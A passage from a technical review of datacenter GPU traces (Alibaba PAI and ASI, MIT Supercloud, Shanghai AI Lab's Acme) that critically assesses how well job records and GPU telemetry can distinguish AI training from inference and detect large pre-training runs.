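AUC does not depend on the base rate, so a classifier can have a high AUC and still have poor precision when positives are rare. Lyu and colleagues also studied a Google trace in which about 1% of jobs failed. A classifier with 80% recall and a 20% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 68% at PAI's failure rate and about 4% at Google's, with the same AUC. A regulator looking for rare large training runs faces a base rate much closer to Google's.

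The classifier may also have used data from after the "first five minutes." The released sensor averages cover an instance's whole life, so for a six-hour job they mostly describe what happened later. If the prediction used these averages, the classifier had information that was not yet available at five minutes, and its scores are too high. The team has published its code, which is worth checking for this before relying on the result.

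### Predicting how long a job will run

Weng and colleagues predicted durations with a decision tree that used the group tag, the user and the resources requested. For tasks that recurred at least five times, the estimate was within 25% of the true duration for 78% of instances. The group tag improved the predictions most. Wang and colleagues extend their criticism of name-based predictors to this method, but the criticism only partly applies, because the group tag is derived from the script, its parameters and its data.

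A harder test is available in a newer benchmark. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, cleaned the PAI trace so that others could compare methods for predicting duration and scheduling jobs. Papernotes' *ATLAS*, a third-party summary of the paper, gives the main results, so the numbers here are second-hand. The dataset has about 730,000 completed jobs. The duration of a job is

duration = latest end time of any instance − earliest start time of any instance

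The team trained the method on the earliest 70% of jobs, adjusted it on the next 15% and tested it on the last 15%. This split is closer to real use than a random one, because the method is never trained on jobs submitted after the ones it must predict.

| Measure | Simple baseline | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Within 25% of true duration, all jobs | 19.5% | 51.2% |
| Within 25% of true duration, recurring jobs | 28.5% | 58.3% |
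| Within 50% of true duration, all jobs | 36.2% | 70.6% |
| RMSLE (lower is better) | 1.568 | 0.871 |
| Rank correlation (1 is perfect) | 0.690 | 0.912 |

The root mean squared logarithmic error (RMSLE) measures errors as ratios, so a value of 0.871 corresponds to a typical error of a factor of about 2.4 (e^0.871 ≈ 2.4). The rank correlation of 0.912 means that the method put jobs in nearly the right order of length. That ordering is enough for a good schedule, as with Helios, even when individual estimates are often far off.

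The figure for recurring jobs, 58.3%, is well below the 78% that Weng and colleagues reported, but the two are not directly comparable. Weng and colleagues predicted the average duration of a task's instances and counted instances. The ATLAS benchmark counts jobs, and each job lasts until its final instance ends, so one slow instance can make the estimate inaccurate.

The ATLAS benchmark excludes sensor readings and the machine and GPU type that the scheduler assigned, because none of these is known when a user submits a job. This is right for a scheduler, but an investigator examining a finished job can also use the excluded columns, which include most of the evidence about what the job did on the chip. A method that ranks well on ATLAS does so without that evidence.

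### Why neither prediction reveals a job's purpose

Like the Helios method, these forecasts predict a job's duration from similar earlier jobs without determining what those jobs were for. The log records the duration and outcome of every finished job but not its purpose, so a benchmark can include 730,000 correct durations, but nobody can build an equivalent one for training and inference from the released tables. Predicting failure doesn't help distinguish the two either, because a missing input file or a memory shortage can stop either kind of job.

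The work on recurring jobs could help with classification. Someone with access to the scripts could label one job in each group as training or inference and apply that label to the rest, which would cover most of the cluster's tasks with far less reading. Alibaba could have done this in 2020, but an outside researcher cannot, because the public trace has the codes without the scripts. The labels would also last only as long as the jobs stayed the same, since editing a script's parameters could give the job a new group tag and leave it unlabeled. On the later Alibaba cluster, users declare the job type themselves.

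## MIT Supercloud: naming the model architecture from GPU telemetry

Alibaba's public trace lacks reliable job types because the company was logging other people's work. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory avoided this problem by running several thousand jobs themselves and recording what the hardware did. These jobs became the labelled part of the MIT Supercloud dataset. The laboratory then used them in a public challenge to identify a job's neural network architecture from GPU readings alone.

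### The cluster and its ordinary jobs

Anyone at MIT can submit a job to TX-GAIA, the supercomputer behind the dataset, according to MIT News' *Taking a magnifying glass to data center operations*. Samsi and colleagues describe 224 servers with two NVIDIA V100 GPUs each, or 448 GPUs, and 480 servers without GPUs, while MIT News puts the machine at nearly 900 GPUs. Besides the scheduler records, the dataset has CPU, memory and file readings for each job every ten seconds, and much more frequent readings from every GPU. By 2021 the team had CPU data from more than a million jobs and almost 90,000 GPU time series, each the sequence of readings from one GPU during one job.

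The median GPU job on the cluster ran for about four minutes, and 85% of jobs used a single GPU, with a median utilization of 23%. Half of the jobs on two GPUs had a utilization close to zero. Among jobs spread over several servers, half had a utilization near zero and the other half were above 80%. Samsi and colleagues suggest that the idle jobs came from people developing or debugging code and that the busy ones were mature programs.

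Across all jobs, power, GPU utilization, memory utilization and the two temperatures were strongly correlated, so a job that ranked high on one usually ranked high on the rest. The amount of memory in use was largely independent of them. A classifier given all these readings therefore gets less independent information than the number of readings suggests.

### Who labelled the jobs

*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes 3,430 jobs. The team ran widely used networks from public code and labelled each run by hand. They sorted the jobs into ten families, which divide into 26 classes because some families include several variants.

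| Family | Type of data | Variants | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | images | 9 | 1,431 |
| VGG | images | 3 | 560 |
| Inception | images | 2 | 484 |
| ResNet | images | 6 | 464 |
| BERT | text | 1 | 189 |
| DistilBERT | text | 1 | 172 |
| SchNet | graphs | 1 | 39 |
| DimeNet | graphs | 1 | 33 |
| NNConv | graphs | 1 | 32 |
| PNA | graphs | 1 | 27 |

Graphs here are data made of linked points, such as the atoms in a molecule. The paper gives inconsistent job counts for the language models, with a second table listing 185 for BERT and 241 for DistilBERT. The total is also well below the 6,000 labelled jobs that Samsi and colleagues reported a year earlier, and neither paper explains the difference.

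These labels are more trustworthy than a user's job name because the people who wrote them had started the jobs. But they describe the laboratory's own runs, which used more than five GPUs each on average, while most ordinary jobs on the cluster used one.

None of the labelled jobs is inference. Tang and colleagues call them "AI training jobs", and the 2022 list has no inference runs, although Samsi and colleagues had planned to add them. Researchers therefore can't use the labelled data to test whether a classifier separates training from inference, which newer detectors, such as the one in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), aim to do.

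### One minute of telemetry

Runs in the labelled set have different lengths, and most classifiers need inputs of equal size, so Tang and colleagues took a window of about 60 seconds from each GPU time series and dropped runs shorter than that. They released seven versions of the data. One has the first minute of each series, one has the middle minute, and five have a minute from a random point.

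Each example is a table with 540 rows, one per moment, and seven columns:

- GPU utilization
- memory utilization
- free memory
- memory in use
- GPU temperature
- memory temperature
- power draw

Free memory and memory in use add up to roughly the chip's capacity, so they carry nearly the same information. The examples include no network traffic or CPU readings.

The classifier assigns each example to one of the 26 classes. The score is accuracy, the fraction of examples it classifies correctly. The version with the middle minute has 14,213 training examples and 3,554 test examples.

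### Reducing the minute to 28 numbers

A table of 540 rows and seven columns has 3,780 numbers, many of them nearly redundant because neighbouring readings are alike. Tang and colleagues put the columns on a common scale, then tried two ways of shrinking the table. The first was principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces correlated numbers with a smaller set of combinations that keep most of the variation. They tried sets of 28 to 512 combinations.

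The second method compares the sensors in pairs. If M is the table of readings, it computes

C = MᵀM

which is a table of seven rows and seven columns. The entry for sensors i and j is

Cᵢⱼ = Σₜ Mₜᵢ · Mₜⱼ

where t runs over the 540 moments. When each column averages zero, this is the covariance of the two sensors, up to a constant factor. It is large if they rise and fall together and near zero if they vary independently. Suppose that utilization over four moments is 1, −1, 1, −1 and power is the same. The entry is then 4. If power had been 1, 1, −1, −1, the entry would be 0. Since Cᵢⱼ equals Cⱼᵢ, only 28 of the 49 entries are distinct, and these 28 numbers are the classifier's whole input.

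The sum over t does not depend on the order of the rows, so shuffling all 540 would leave the 28 numbers unchanged. A covariance classifier therefore can't use the rhythm of the training steps. It can only use how strongly each reading varied, how the readings moved together and, where a column's average isn't zero, that column's general level.

### The models and their scores

Tang and colleagues trained several standard classifiers on these inputs. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. XGBoost builds its trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The team also trained long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), neural networks that process a series step by step and retain information from earlier steps. Some also had convolutional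 layers (CNN-LSTM), which slide small filters along the series to detect short patterns. The LSTMs received all 540 time steps in order.

| Classifier and input | First minute | Middle minute | Random minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, PCA | 82.13% | 80.84% | 76.62% |
| SVM, covariance | 67.24% | 73.21% | 71.66% |
| Random forest, PCA | 83.17% | 89.76% | 85.58% |
| Random forest, covariance | 81.80% | 93.02% | 90.05% |
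| XGBoost, covariance | not tried | not tried | 88.47% |
| LSTM, one layer | 82.57% | 92.09% | 90.81% |
| LSTM, two layers | 80.51% | 91.90% | 90.52% |
| CNN-LSTM, 128 units | 82.65% | 89.90% | 90.55% |
| CNN-LSTM, 256 units | 67.60% | 89.36% | 88.61% |
| CNN-LSTM, 512 units | 64.45% | 65.67% | 73.80% |
| CNN-LSTM, 512 units, small filters | 66.26% | 71.47% | 75.21% |

The random column uses the first of the five random versions. On the other four, the random forest with covariances scored between 90.0% and 90.9%.

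The best accuracy is 93.02% across 26 classes. A classifier that always chose the most common class would be right about 7% of the time, so GPU readings clearly contain a lot of information about which of these networks was running.

The LSTMs use the order of the readings, but on the middle minute they did no better than the winning method, which discards it. Tang and colleagues suspect that their neural networks overfitted, meaning that they learned accidental details of the training examples, and think that more data and tuning could reverse the ranking. The LSTM scores may also be slightly too high, because the team reported the best validation accuracy reached during training under a heading of test accuracy. If the validation and test sets were the same, the team used the test answers to choose the stopping point.

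In the XGBoost model, the three most important of the 28 numbers were the variance of GPU utilization, the variance of power draw, and a covariance between "GPU % Utilization and CPU % Utilization". The input has no CPU column, so "CPU % Utilization" is probably a mistake for memory utilization.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance on rare classes. The four graph networks make up only 131 jobs, under 4% of the total. If the GPU series were divided among classes as the jobs are, a classifier that got every graph network wrong could still score 96%. Tang and colleagues don't report per-class scores or which classes their models confused. Mistaking VGG16 for VGG19, two versions of one design, would hardly matter to an investigator, but mistaking a language model for an image model would.

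### The first minute of a job

Almost all the models did worst on the first minute. The random forest with covariances fell from 93.02% accuracy on the middle minute to 81.80% on the first. Tang and colleagues suggest that programs spend the first minute loading and preparing data, which looks much the same whatever network they then run.

An operator who wanted to stop a forbidden job early would have to rely on such a minute. The middle minute is also impractical, because nobody knows where the middle of a job is until the job ends. The random minute is the closest match to spot checks on running jobs, and the best models reached about 91% on it. That figure slightly overstates how well spot checks would work, because the random minutes came from finished runs that had lasted long enough to be included.

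### Where the 95% figure comes from

Later policy work on AI cites 95% accuracy across ten architectures. *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques for Downstream Machine Learning* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up to the challenge paper by an overlapping team, is the source of that figure. It used the same 3,430 jobs but took readings from each entire run. No model in the challenge paper reached 95%.

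Their most successful method works as follows:

1. Divide each GPU's complete time series into 100 (or 1,000) equal windows.
2. For each window and each of the seven sensors, compute the mean or the standard deviation, which measures how much the readings vary.
3. Reduce the resulting 700 (or 7,000) numbers with PCA.
4. Train a classifier on them, either an SVM, a random forest or a nearest-neighbours method, which looks up the most similar training examples and copies their label.

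For a one-hour job, each of the 100 windows covers 36 seconds and about 360 readings. Averages over 36 seconds lose individual training steps but keep the job's broad course, such as a slow start or a pause. Weiss and colleagues also tried the largest Fourier coefficients, which describe a series as a sum of regular waves, and these came a close second. In every experiment, the best model using one of the new methods reached at least 95%.

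Weiss and colleagues describe this as a gain of 5% over earlier work, but they compared it with their own rerun of the one-stretch approach, which did best on the middle of the run, at 90%. That is close to the 89.76% that Tang and colleagues got from a random forest with PCA. They did not rerun the covariance method that had scored 93.02%. The gain over that score is about two points, and the two results come from somewhat different sets of examples.

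"Ten architectures" also needs correcting. Ten is the number of families, but Tang and colleagues scored their models on 26 classes. Weiss and colleagues don't state how many classes they used. If they used 26, the policy version understates the result, because a classifier that identifies the right variant also identifies the right family, so its score over ten families would be at least as high.

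More importantly, the 95% applies only to finished jobs. Weiss and colleagues needed the complete run to make their windows, and they left early classification for future work. In August 2022, MIT News presented 95% as the accuracy the challenge invited researchers to reach, which may have helped spread the figure without its conditions.

Researchers still use the data for other purposes. *COMPASS* (2026) used about 1.3 billion samples from it to test whether a tool for analysing computer performance could handle data on that scale. *Minos* (2026), which classifies GPU workloads by performance and power, cites the challenge.

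### Parts of one job in both training and test data

The labelled jobs produced 19,481 GPU series, averaging 5.7 per job, and each series is a separate example with its job's label. Series from the same job should be similar because its GPUs work in step. If they appear in both the training and test sets, they can inflate the score, as the repeated failures at Philly could.

Weiss and colleagues split the series at random with a standard tool, 80% for training and 20% for testing. The tool keeps the share of each class equal in both parts but has no means of keeping a job's series together. For a test series from a job with g GPUs, the chance that at least one other series from that job is in the training data is about

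1 − 0.2^(g−1)

The chance that a test series has another series from the same job in the training data is 80% for a job with two GPUs and 99.97% for a job with six. At most 3,430 of the series can come from single-GPU jobs, so at least 82% come from multi-GPU jobs. Therefore, roughly two-thirds or more of the test series probably had another series from the same job in the training data. Tang and colleagues also split by series and don't mention keeping jobs together.

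The published scores don't show how much this raised them. The full dataset has scrambled job codes that identify which series come from the same job, so a researcher could repeat the experiment with all of a job's series in either the training set or the test set. The challenge files alone are not enough, because they contain only the readings and class labels.

Splitting by user, the remedy for Philly's log, doesn't help here because the laboratory ran all the labelled jobs, using one set of public programs. A class such as "ResNet50" therefore represents the network together with the code, images and settings that came with it. In Microsoft's tests, batch size and placement alone could nearly double the GPU utilization of ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 that someone else trains with other settings might look quite different from the laboratory's version, and the 3,430 jobs include no outside runs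 to check this against.

The GPUs were also all V100s with 32 GB of memory, so the classifier was trained on power and memory readings within that chip's range. The newer GPUs at Samsung SDS drew far more power than a V100 can. An operator could convert power to a share of each chip's maximum, but someone would have to test whether the patterns hold on a different chip.

### Choosing from a list and recognizing the unknown

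Every test example in the challenge belongs to one of the 26 classes, so the classifier only has to find the best match. Write pₖ(x) for the score that it gives class k on seeing the readings x. In a random forest this can be the share of trees that vote for k. The rule is then

answer = the class k with the highest pₖ(x), for k = 1, …, 26

This rule always picks a name from the list, so it would label a protein simulation, a video renderer or a network invented last month as a U-Net, a BERT or another listed model. If one job in ten on a real cluster trained a listed network, and the classifier were right about 95% of those, it would name about 9.5% of all jobs correctly and the other 90.5% incorrectly.

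A common repair is to set a threshold τ:

answer = the class k with the highest pₖ(x) if that score is at least τ, otherwise "unknown"

This works only if unfamiliar jobs get low scores, and they may not, because a classifier can be confidently wrong about data unlike anything it has seen. Finding a good τ therefore requires testing on unfamiliar jobs. *CWD* (2022), a study of cloud computing, trained a classifier on runs of four programs, including the MySQL database and the website software WordPress. It tested the classifier on two programs that were not in the training data and looked for a threshold at which two workloads should count as similar. Six programs are too few to settle much, but the design addresses an operator's problem of handling jobs the classifier has never seen.

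The MIT data would allow a similar test. A researcher could train the classifier without BERT and DistilBERT, then count how often it labeled those jobs "unknown" and how often it labeled them as image networks. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Weiss and colleagues report such an experiment. Leaving out these two models would be especially informative because they are the only language models on the list and neither is built to write text. The large text-generating models that became prominent soon afterwards would all have been unknown to this classifier.

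## Acme, 2023: jobs that build large language models

In 2023 Shanghai AI Laboratory used two clusters, Seren and Kalos, only to develop large language models, which were missing from the MIT challenge. The clusters belong to a datacenter called Acme and have 4,704 NVIDIA A100 GPUs between them. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) covers the 1.09 million jobs the clusters ran from March to August, mostly for language models with between 7 billion and 123 billion weights.

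The trace is useful for studying whether a job's records can show which stage of building a model the job belongs to. Identifying the architecture would be pointless here because nearly all of these models are transformers.

### What the laboratory released

The job table in Shanghai AI Lab's public *AcmeTrace* lists each job's scrambled user code, server and GPU counts, start and end times, final status and "type". Hu, Ye and colleagues inferred the types from the division of the laboratory that ran each job and from metadata such as job names. The types are probably mostly right, because nobody at the laboratory had a reason to disguise a job, but the release omits the job names, so outsiders can't check.

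The release also has only 880,740 of the 1.09 million jobs described in the paper. Both have about 410,000 CPU-only jobs, so the roughly 213,000 missing jobs all used GPUs. The documentation doesn't explain why they are missing.

The documentation defines duration as the time from start to end, but in both sample rows from Kalos it is the time from submission to end. One 64-GPU job waited 10 seconds and ran for 8, but its duration is listed as 18 seconds, which more than doubles its GPU time. If the whole file has this fault, it proportionally inflates the durations of short jobs with long waits the most. An analyst should recalculate durations from the start and end times.

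The release includes hardware readings for every server at 15-second intervals, but the job table doesn't name the servers each job used. Nobody outside the laboratory can match readings to jobs, so the stage labels can't be used to train a classifier on GPU telemetry.

### Five stages and their records

| Stage | What happens | Jobs in the Acme trace |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Programs collect and clean text and cut it into word fragments | Probably many of the CPU-only jobs |
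| Pre-training | The model learns from a very large body of text | Few jobs, often with over 100 GPUs |
| Alignment | Developers adapt the model to users' requests, often by fine-tuning | Fine-tuning has its own label, in Seren only |
| Evaluation | The model takes standard tests | Most of the GPU jobs, typically with under four GPUs |
| Deployment | The model answers users | None, because the laboratory serves its models from another cluster |

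Evaluation starts before pre-training ends. The laboratory tested every checkpoint on about 60 sets of questions. At first it submitted each set as a separate job, so a run with 50 checkpoints would have produced about 3,000 evaluation jobs. These jobs only run the model forward, so they are offline inference.

Some of the types don't describe a stage. Jobs for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, share a single label that includes pre-training, so a search for the pre-training label alone would miss multimodal pre-training runs. Debugging jobs request anything from a few GPUs to a great many, and some jobs are labeled only "Other".

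### Many tests, few training runs

| GPU jobs | Share of jobs | Share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, Kalos | 92.9% | 0.8% |
| Pre-training, Kalos | 3.2% | 94.0% |
| Pre-training, Seren | 0.9% | 69.5% |

The average pre-training job in Kalos used about 3,400 times as much GPU time as the average evaluation job. A classifier that detects pre-training jobs with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 39% in Kalos and 15% in Seren. Most of its false positives in Kalos would be evaluation jobs.

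A much simpler rule does better. In their conference slides, Hu, Ye and colleagues report that the 5% of Kalos jobs with more than 256 GPUs took about 96% of the GPU time. Suppose an operator flags all of these and nothing else. Only 4% of GPU time is then outside the flagged jobs, so at least 90 of the 94 points that belong to pre-training must be inside them. It follows that:

- precision by GPU time is at least 90/96, or 94%
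- recall by GPU time is at least 90/94, or 96%
- precision by number of jobs is at most 3.2/5, or 64%

The operator needs only one column of the scheduler record to apply the rule. The guarantee is weaker in Seren, where jobs with more than 64 GPUs took about 75% of the GPU time. The same calculation there gives a minimum precision of 59% and a minimum recall of 64%. The absence of serving jobs also helps the rule, because a large service could occupy hundreds of GPUs too.

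A small share of jobs also used most of the GPU time on a later cluster in Japan, but identifying them would take a lower threshold. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes 800 GPUs that one project used to adapt two existing models of about 70 billion weights to medical text. Jobs on 17 or more eight-GPU servers made up 3.3% of jobs and 73.3% of GPU time. Much of the continued pre-training ran on 17 to 32 servers, or 136 to 256 GPUs, so a rule that required more than 256 GPUs would have missed it. Use later shifted to jobs of 3 to 16 servers, probably for fine-tuning.

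### GPUs at 0% or 100%

Median GPU utilization was 97% in Seren and 99% in Kalos, compared with 4% on Alibaba's platform in 2020. Most readings were close to either 0% or 100%. Hu, Ye and colleagues attribute the high readings to language models' heavy computing needs and some of the low ones to jobs that crashed before they used a GPU. Median SM activity, the stricter measure, was about 40%.

Half of the GPUs in Kalos had more than 60 of their 80 GB of memory in use. About 30% of GPUs were idle, drawing 60 watts, while 22.1% in Seren and 12.5% in Kalos drew more than their rated 400 watts. In Seren, the network cards that connect the servers were idle over 60% of the time, and they sent about as much as they received. This balance is expected when GPUs exchange gradients. In Alibaba's trace, by contrast, most tasks received far more than they sent.

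All these figures cover a whole cluster, with no breakdown by stage. Konishi and colleagues come closer by splitting utilization by job size:

| Servers in the job | Median GPU utilization |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23.4% |
| 2 | 17.7% |
| 3 to 16 | 42.0% to 92.2%, depending on size |
| 17 to 32 | 98.4% |

Low average utilization suggests a small job, such as data preparation or a test. High utilization is less informative, because pre-training, some fine-tuning and the busy part of an evaluation can all produce it. The number of GPUs separates large training runs from small jobs at least as well as utilization does, and it can be recorded without a sensor.

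### Pre-training and evaluation over time

The Acme team read each GPU's counters every millisecond while pre-training a model with 123 billion weights on 2,048 GPUs, using two versions of its training software. The first version split the model's layers among groups of GPUs, which often had to wait for one another. The second spread the stored weights over groups of 64 GPUs and recalculated some intermediate results to save memory. The second version had higher peaks of SM activity and shorter idle periods, and it trained about 16% faster. The first needed much more memory for intermediate results, in amounts that varied from GPU to GPU.

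The same model on the same number of GPUs therefore had two profiles, depending on the software. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each piece of text, had much lower SM activity than in either profile. Its GPUs exchange data constantly, and each server in Seren has only one network card. A classifier that relied on steady, intense computing as a signal could have missed this 1,024-GPU run.

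Evaluation has a profile of its own. The team followed a 7-billion-weight model through HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The job lasted a little under four minutes:

1. For the first 29.5% of the time, the program loaded the model and prepared the questions, and the GPU did little.
2. For about half of the time, the model wrote its answers on the GPU.
3. For the last 19%, the CPU tested the answers while the GPU sat idle.

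The laboratory then removed most of the idle time by using separate jobs to load the model onto each server in advance and moving the scoring to CPU-only jobs. This made a full round of tests 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast, but it also removed the idle start and finish that had made evaluation jobs easy to recognize. A classifier built on the old profile would have needed retraining even within the same laboratory.

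Checkpoints may be a more lasting sign of pre-training. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs on which the Korean company Upstage trained a model with 102 billion weights in 2025. GPU utilization stayed above 99% except for short dips about every 2 hours and 13 minutes, when each server wrote around 20 GB to storage. Readings taken every 30 seconds were enough to show this pattern. The time between checkpoints later rose to 3.3 hours and fell to 1.4 as the team trained on longer texts. The Acme team found a way to save checkpoints in the background with far less delay to training. This would shrink the dips in utilization but not the amount written to storage.

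### One training run in five records

Hu, Ye and colleagues also charted the progress of two early pre-training runs, with 104 billion and 123 billion weights. Hardware faults and other problems kept stopping the runs, and developers restarted them by hand. Each restart was a new submission with its own job record. The team put each run's submissions in order using the programs' logs, which gave the first and last training step of each submission. The public release doesn't include those logs.

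Here is an invented run on 1,024 GPUs, with a rule that flags any job above 200,000 GPU hours:

| Job | Status | Hours | GPU hours | Reason it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failed | 62 | 63,488 | A link between GPUs broke |
| 2 | Failed | 0.5 | 512 | Wrong setting |
| 3 | Cancelled | 110 | 112,640 | The loss suddenly rose |
| 4 | Failed | 95 | 97,280 | A server crashed |
| 5 | Completed | 140 | 143,360 | Training finished |
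| Whole run | | 407.5 | 417,280 | |

The run used more than twice the limit, but no single job reached it, so the rule doesn't flag any of them. Counting only completed jobs would include 34% of the run's computing. Adding up all five jobs slightly overstates the training behind the final model, because each restart repeats the steps since the last checkpoint. If three of the interruptions each made the run repeat two hours of training, the total is about 1.5% too high.

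At Acme, cancelled jobs were about 7% of all jobs but used over 60% of GPU resources, while completed jobs used 20% to 30%. Developers cancelled jobs to change settings after the loss jumped, or because a job had hung without an error message. In the Japanese project, cancelled jobs took 73.5% of GPU time. Fewer than 5% of Acme's jobs lasted more than a day, which the team attributes to frequent failures in pre-training, so a rule that looked for single jobs lasting weeks would have found almost no jobs.

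### Joining the pieces

An analyst could link jobs that follow one another closely and have the same user and number of GPUs. This would join the five jobs in the example, but each clue can fail. Acme's developers took turns on call, so a restart may appear under a colleague's user code. The gaps between jobs also vary widely. After NVLink failures, the median time to restart was 0.2 minutes but the average was 95.6 minutes. After network errors, the average was nearly ten hours. A one-hour limit on the gap would join most pieces but split some runs.

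Automatic restarts are easier to link, because a series of large jobs at regular intervals is a strong sign that they belong to one run. Over 73 days, Lablup recorded 224 training sessions that used several servers. These included 12 chains of automatic retries, with 73 attempts in all and a median interval of 11 minutes. Only four chains ended in a successful restart, and most of the failed attempts probably added little GPU time.

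Other recovery software creates fewer job records. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting the speed of pre-training, describes three kinds of recovery: restarting the failed processes on the same servers, replacing only the faulty containers, and rescheduling every server in the job. The first two may not create a new job record. The number of records per run therefore depends partly on the operator's recovery software, and a run with few records may still have had many failures.

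Linked jobs can also belong to more than one model. According to *BootSeer* (2025), a study of how long training jobs take to start, developers sometimes return to an earlier checkpoint and restart several times to find a fault. Different teams may also continue training the same base model in different ways. The records then form a tree, and adding them all up would overstate the compute used to train any one model.

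The cause of a failure helps identify which stage of model development a job belonged to. Hardware and other infrastructure faults caused 11% of the failures that the Acme team classified, but the affected jobs used 82% of the GPU time of all failed jobs. Jobs that failed with an NVLink error had used 800 GPUs for more than 14 hours on average, while jobs that failed with a type error, a common programming mistake, had used 18 GPUs for under a minute. Only 6.7% of evaluation tasks in Kalos had any error, and none failed because of a GPU or NVLink fault. The sample somewhat overstates the role of pre-training, because the logs from Seren covered only pre-training tasks. Still, a large job that ran for many hours before a hardware fault stopped it was very probably pre-training. A cluster operator can look up the cause in its logs, but the public job table has only the final status.

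## Alibaba ASI, 2025: job types declared by users

At Acme, the researchers worked out each job's type from its name and the team that ran it, and none of the jobs was a live service. A later trace from Alibaba includes live services running alongside training, and users state what each job is for.

*Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes six months of work in 2025 on Alibaba Serverless Infrastructure (ASI), which rents GPUs to departments inside the company. About 14 million jobs came from 81 departments, in businesses such as online shopping, advertising, logistics and finance. ASI started the period with 111,321 GPUs, according to Zhang and Liao (2026), who analyzed the released files in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*. It ended with 155,410 GPUs in 37,707 servers, so changes in cluster-wide figures may reflect new hardware as well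 as new behavior.

### What Alibaba recorded and what it released

Monitoring software measured the hardware use of every running task every 20 seconds. The public files contain much coarser data, in four tables. In the table below, a pod is the package in which the cluster software starts one instance of a task.

| Table | Contents | Main weakness for classification |
|---|---|---|
| Pod-hours | GPU-hours, average utilization, job type, priority and GPU model for each pod | One average per hour |
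| Server-hours | GPU model, number of GPUs and CPU capacity of each server | Describes machines; changes only once a day |
| Network-element-hours | Hourly records from network equipment | Describes equipment, not jobs |
| Execution summary | What each pod requested, how long it waited and ran, and whether it became ready | Lacks many of the early records |

Each hourly average replaces 180 readings, so it hides the rhythm of training steps, as do the averages in Alibaba's 2020 trace. Meiyi Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, used the trace to estimate how much the cluster could cut its electricity use at short notice, and used public power logs from other machines to check how much variation an hourly average can hide. In a log from LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on to a frozen model, power over five minutes was 48% of the hourly average at the tenth percentile.

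The job identifier is blank in 89% of the execution records that Zhang and Liao used. Without it, an analyst can't add up the pods of one job or link a restarted run to its earlier attempts. It is also hard to prevent a job's pods from appearing in both the training and test data of a classifier, which was a weakness of the MIT experiments. Zhang and Liao split their data by machine, but a job that runs on several machines can still have pods in both sets.

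Published counts also use different units. Li and colleagues count 14 million jobs, Zhang and Liao count 40.5 million execution records, and Meiyi Li extracted 77.8 million separate periods of execution. A "share of jobs" computed from the public files could mean a share of any of these.

### The declared types and their shares

Users gave each job one of four main types: online inference, offline inference, training, or development (an interactive session for writing and debugging code). The training type covers jobs ranging from short fine-tuning to thousands of hours of training from scratch.

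Users also declared a kind of model: generative AI (which produces text, images or video), recommendation, computer vision, embedding (which turns an input into a list of numbers for tasks such as search) or a model still under development.

| Declared job type | Share of the workload | High-priority part | Generative AI part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online inference | 54.6% | 99.6% | 27% |
| Offline inference | 21.6% | 1.4% | 98% |
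| Training | 19.5% | 94.1% | 71% |
| Development | 3.4% | 99.6% | 1% |
| Other | 1.0% | not given | not given |

Li and colleagues don't state whether the workload shares count jobs or GPU-hours, but GPU-hours seem much more likely. They write that classical models took roughly 70% of the GPU-hours of online inference, which fits the 27% for generative AI, so at least that column counts GPU-hours.

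The priority figures offer another way to check whether the workload shares count GPU-hours or jobs. If they count GPU-hours, multiplying them by the priority split gives low-priority jobs about 23% of GPU time. The cluster's reservations give a separate estimate of 27%, because high-priority jobs reserved 68% of GPU capacity on average and all jobs together reserved 93%, which leaves low-priority jobs with 25/93 of the reserved time. The two estimates are close, which would be a coincidence if the shares counted jobs. This suggests that the shares count GPU-hours but doesn't prove it. Adding up the GPU-hours of each type in the pod-hour table could settle the question.

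On this reading, training took about a fifth of GPU time. A detector that catches 95% of training GPU-hours and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would have a precision of about 82% by GPU-hours. Its precision by number of jobs is unknown because the paper doesn't give the share of jobs that were training.

The table also shows that recognizing a job's model is not enough to tell whether the job is training. About 28% of generative AI's GPU time went to training, 30% to online inference and nearly all the rest to offline inference. A classifier that recognized every generative model and labeled all of those jobs as training would mislabel about 72% of that GPU time.

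### How far to trust a declared label

ASI is the best of these traces for comparing training with live serving, because Philly, Helios, PAI and Acme have no labels that separate the two. ASI's users had little reason to lie about job types, since they worked for the same company and prices depended on priority. Li and colleagues mention no discount for declaring a job as training or inference, but they don't describe checking the declared types against the jobs' code or hardware readings.

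Meiyi Li found that 113,940 of 36.7 million pods (0.3%) carried conflicting job types or priorities. This low rate shows that the labels are mostly consistent, but consistent labels can still be wrong. For example, a team that copied settings from an old training job and forgot to change the type would mislabel its service the same way in every record.

Small labeling errors in a large class matter a lot for a smaller one. If 2% of online inference were mislabeled as training, those jobs would make up more than 5% of everything labeled training, because online inference is so much larger. A classifier that made no mistakes would then seem to miss more than 5% of training.

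Some labels also describe the purpose of a session rather than what the GPU did. If a developer fine-tunes a small model in an interactive session, the session is still labelled "development". A reinforcement learning job would need two labels, because the model generates answers and then learns from them. Li and colleagues note that the trace does not separate subtypes such as LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning.

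Both independent studies used the job types as users declared them. Zhang and Liao used job type as one of nine inputs for predicting whether a pod would become ready to run, and Meiyi Li used it to choose a power estimate. Neither tried to predict the job type from the readings.

### GPU utilization

Training tasks had the highest GPU utilization of the four types, and development tasks had the lowest. Median utilization for online inference was only 6%. Li and colleagues plot the distribution for training but don't state its median, so the text gives no cut-off for separating training from serving. The readings are cleaner than PAI's because few ASI jobs share a GPU, so most readings belong to one job.

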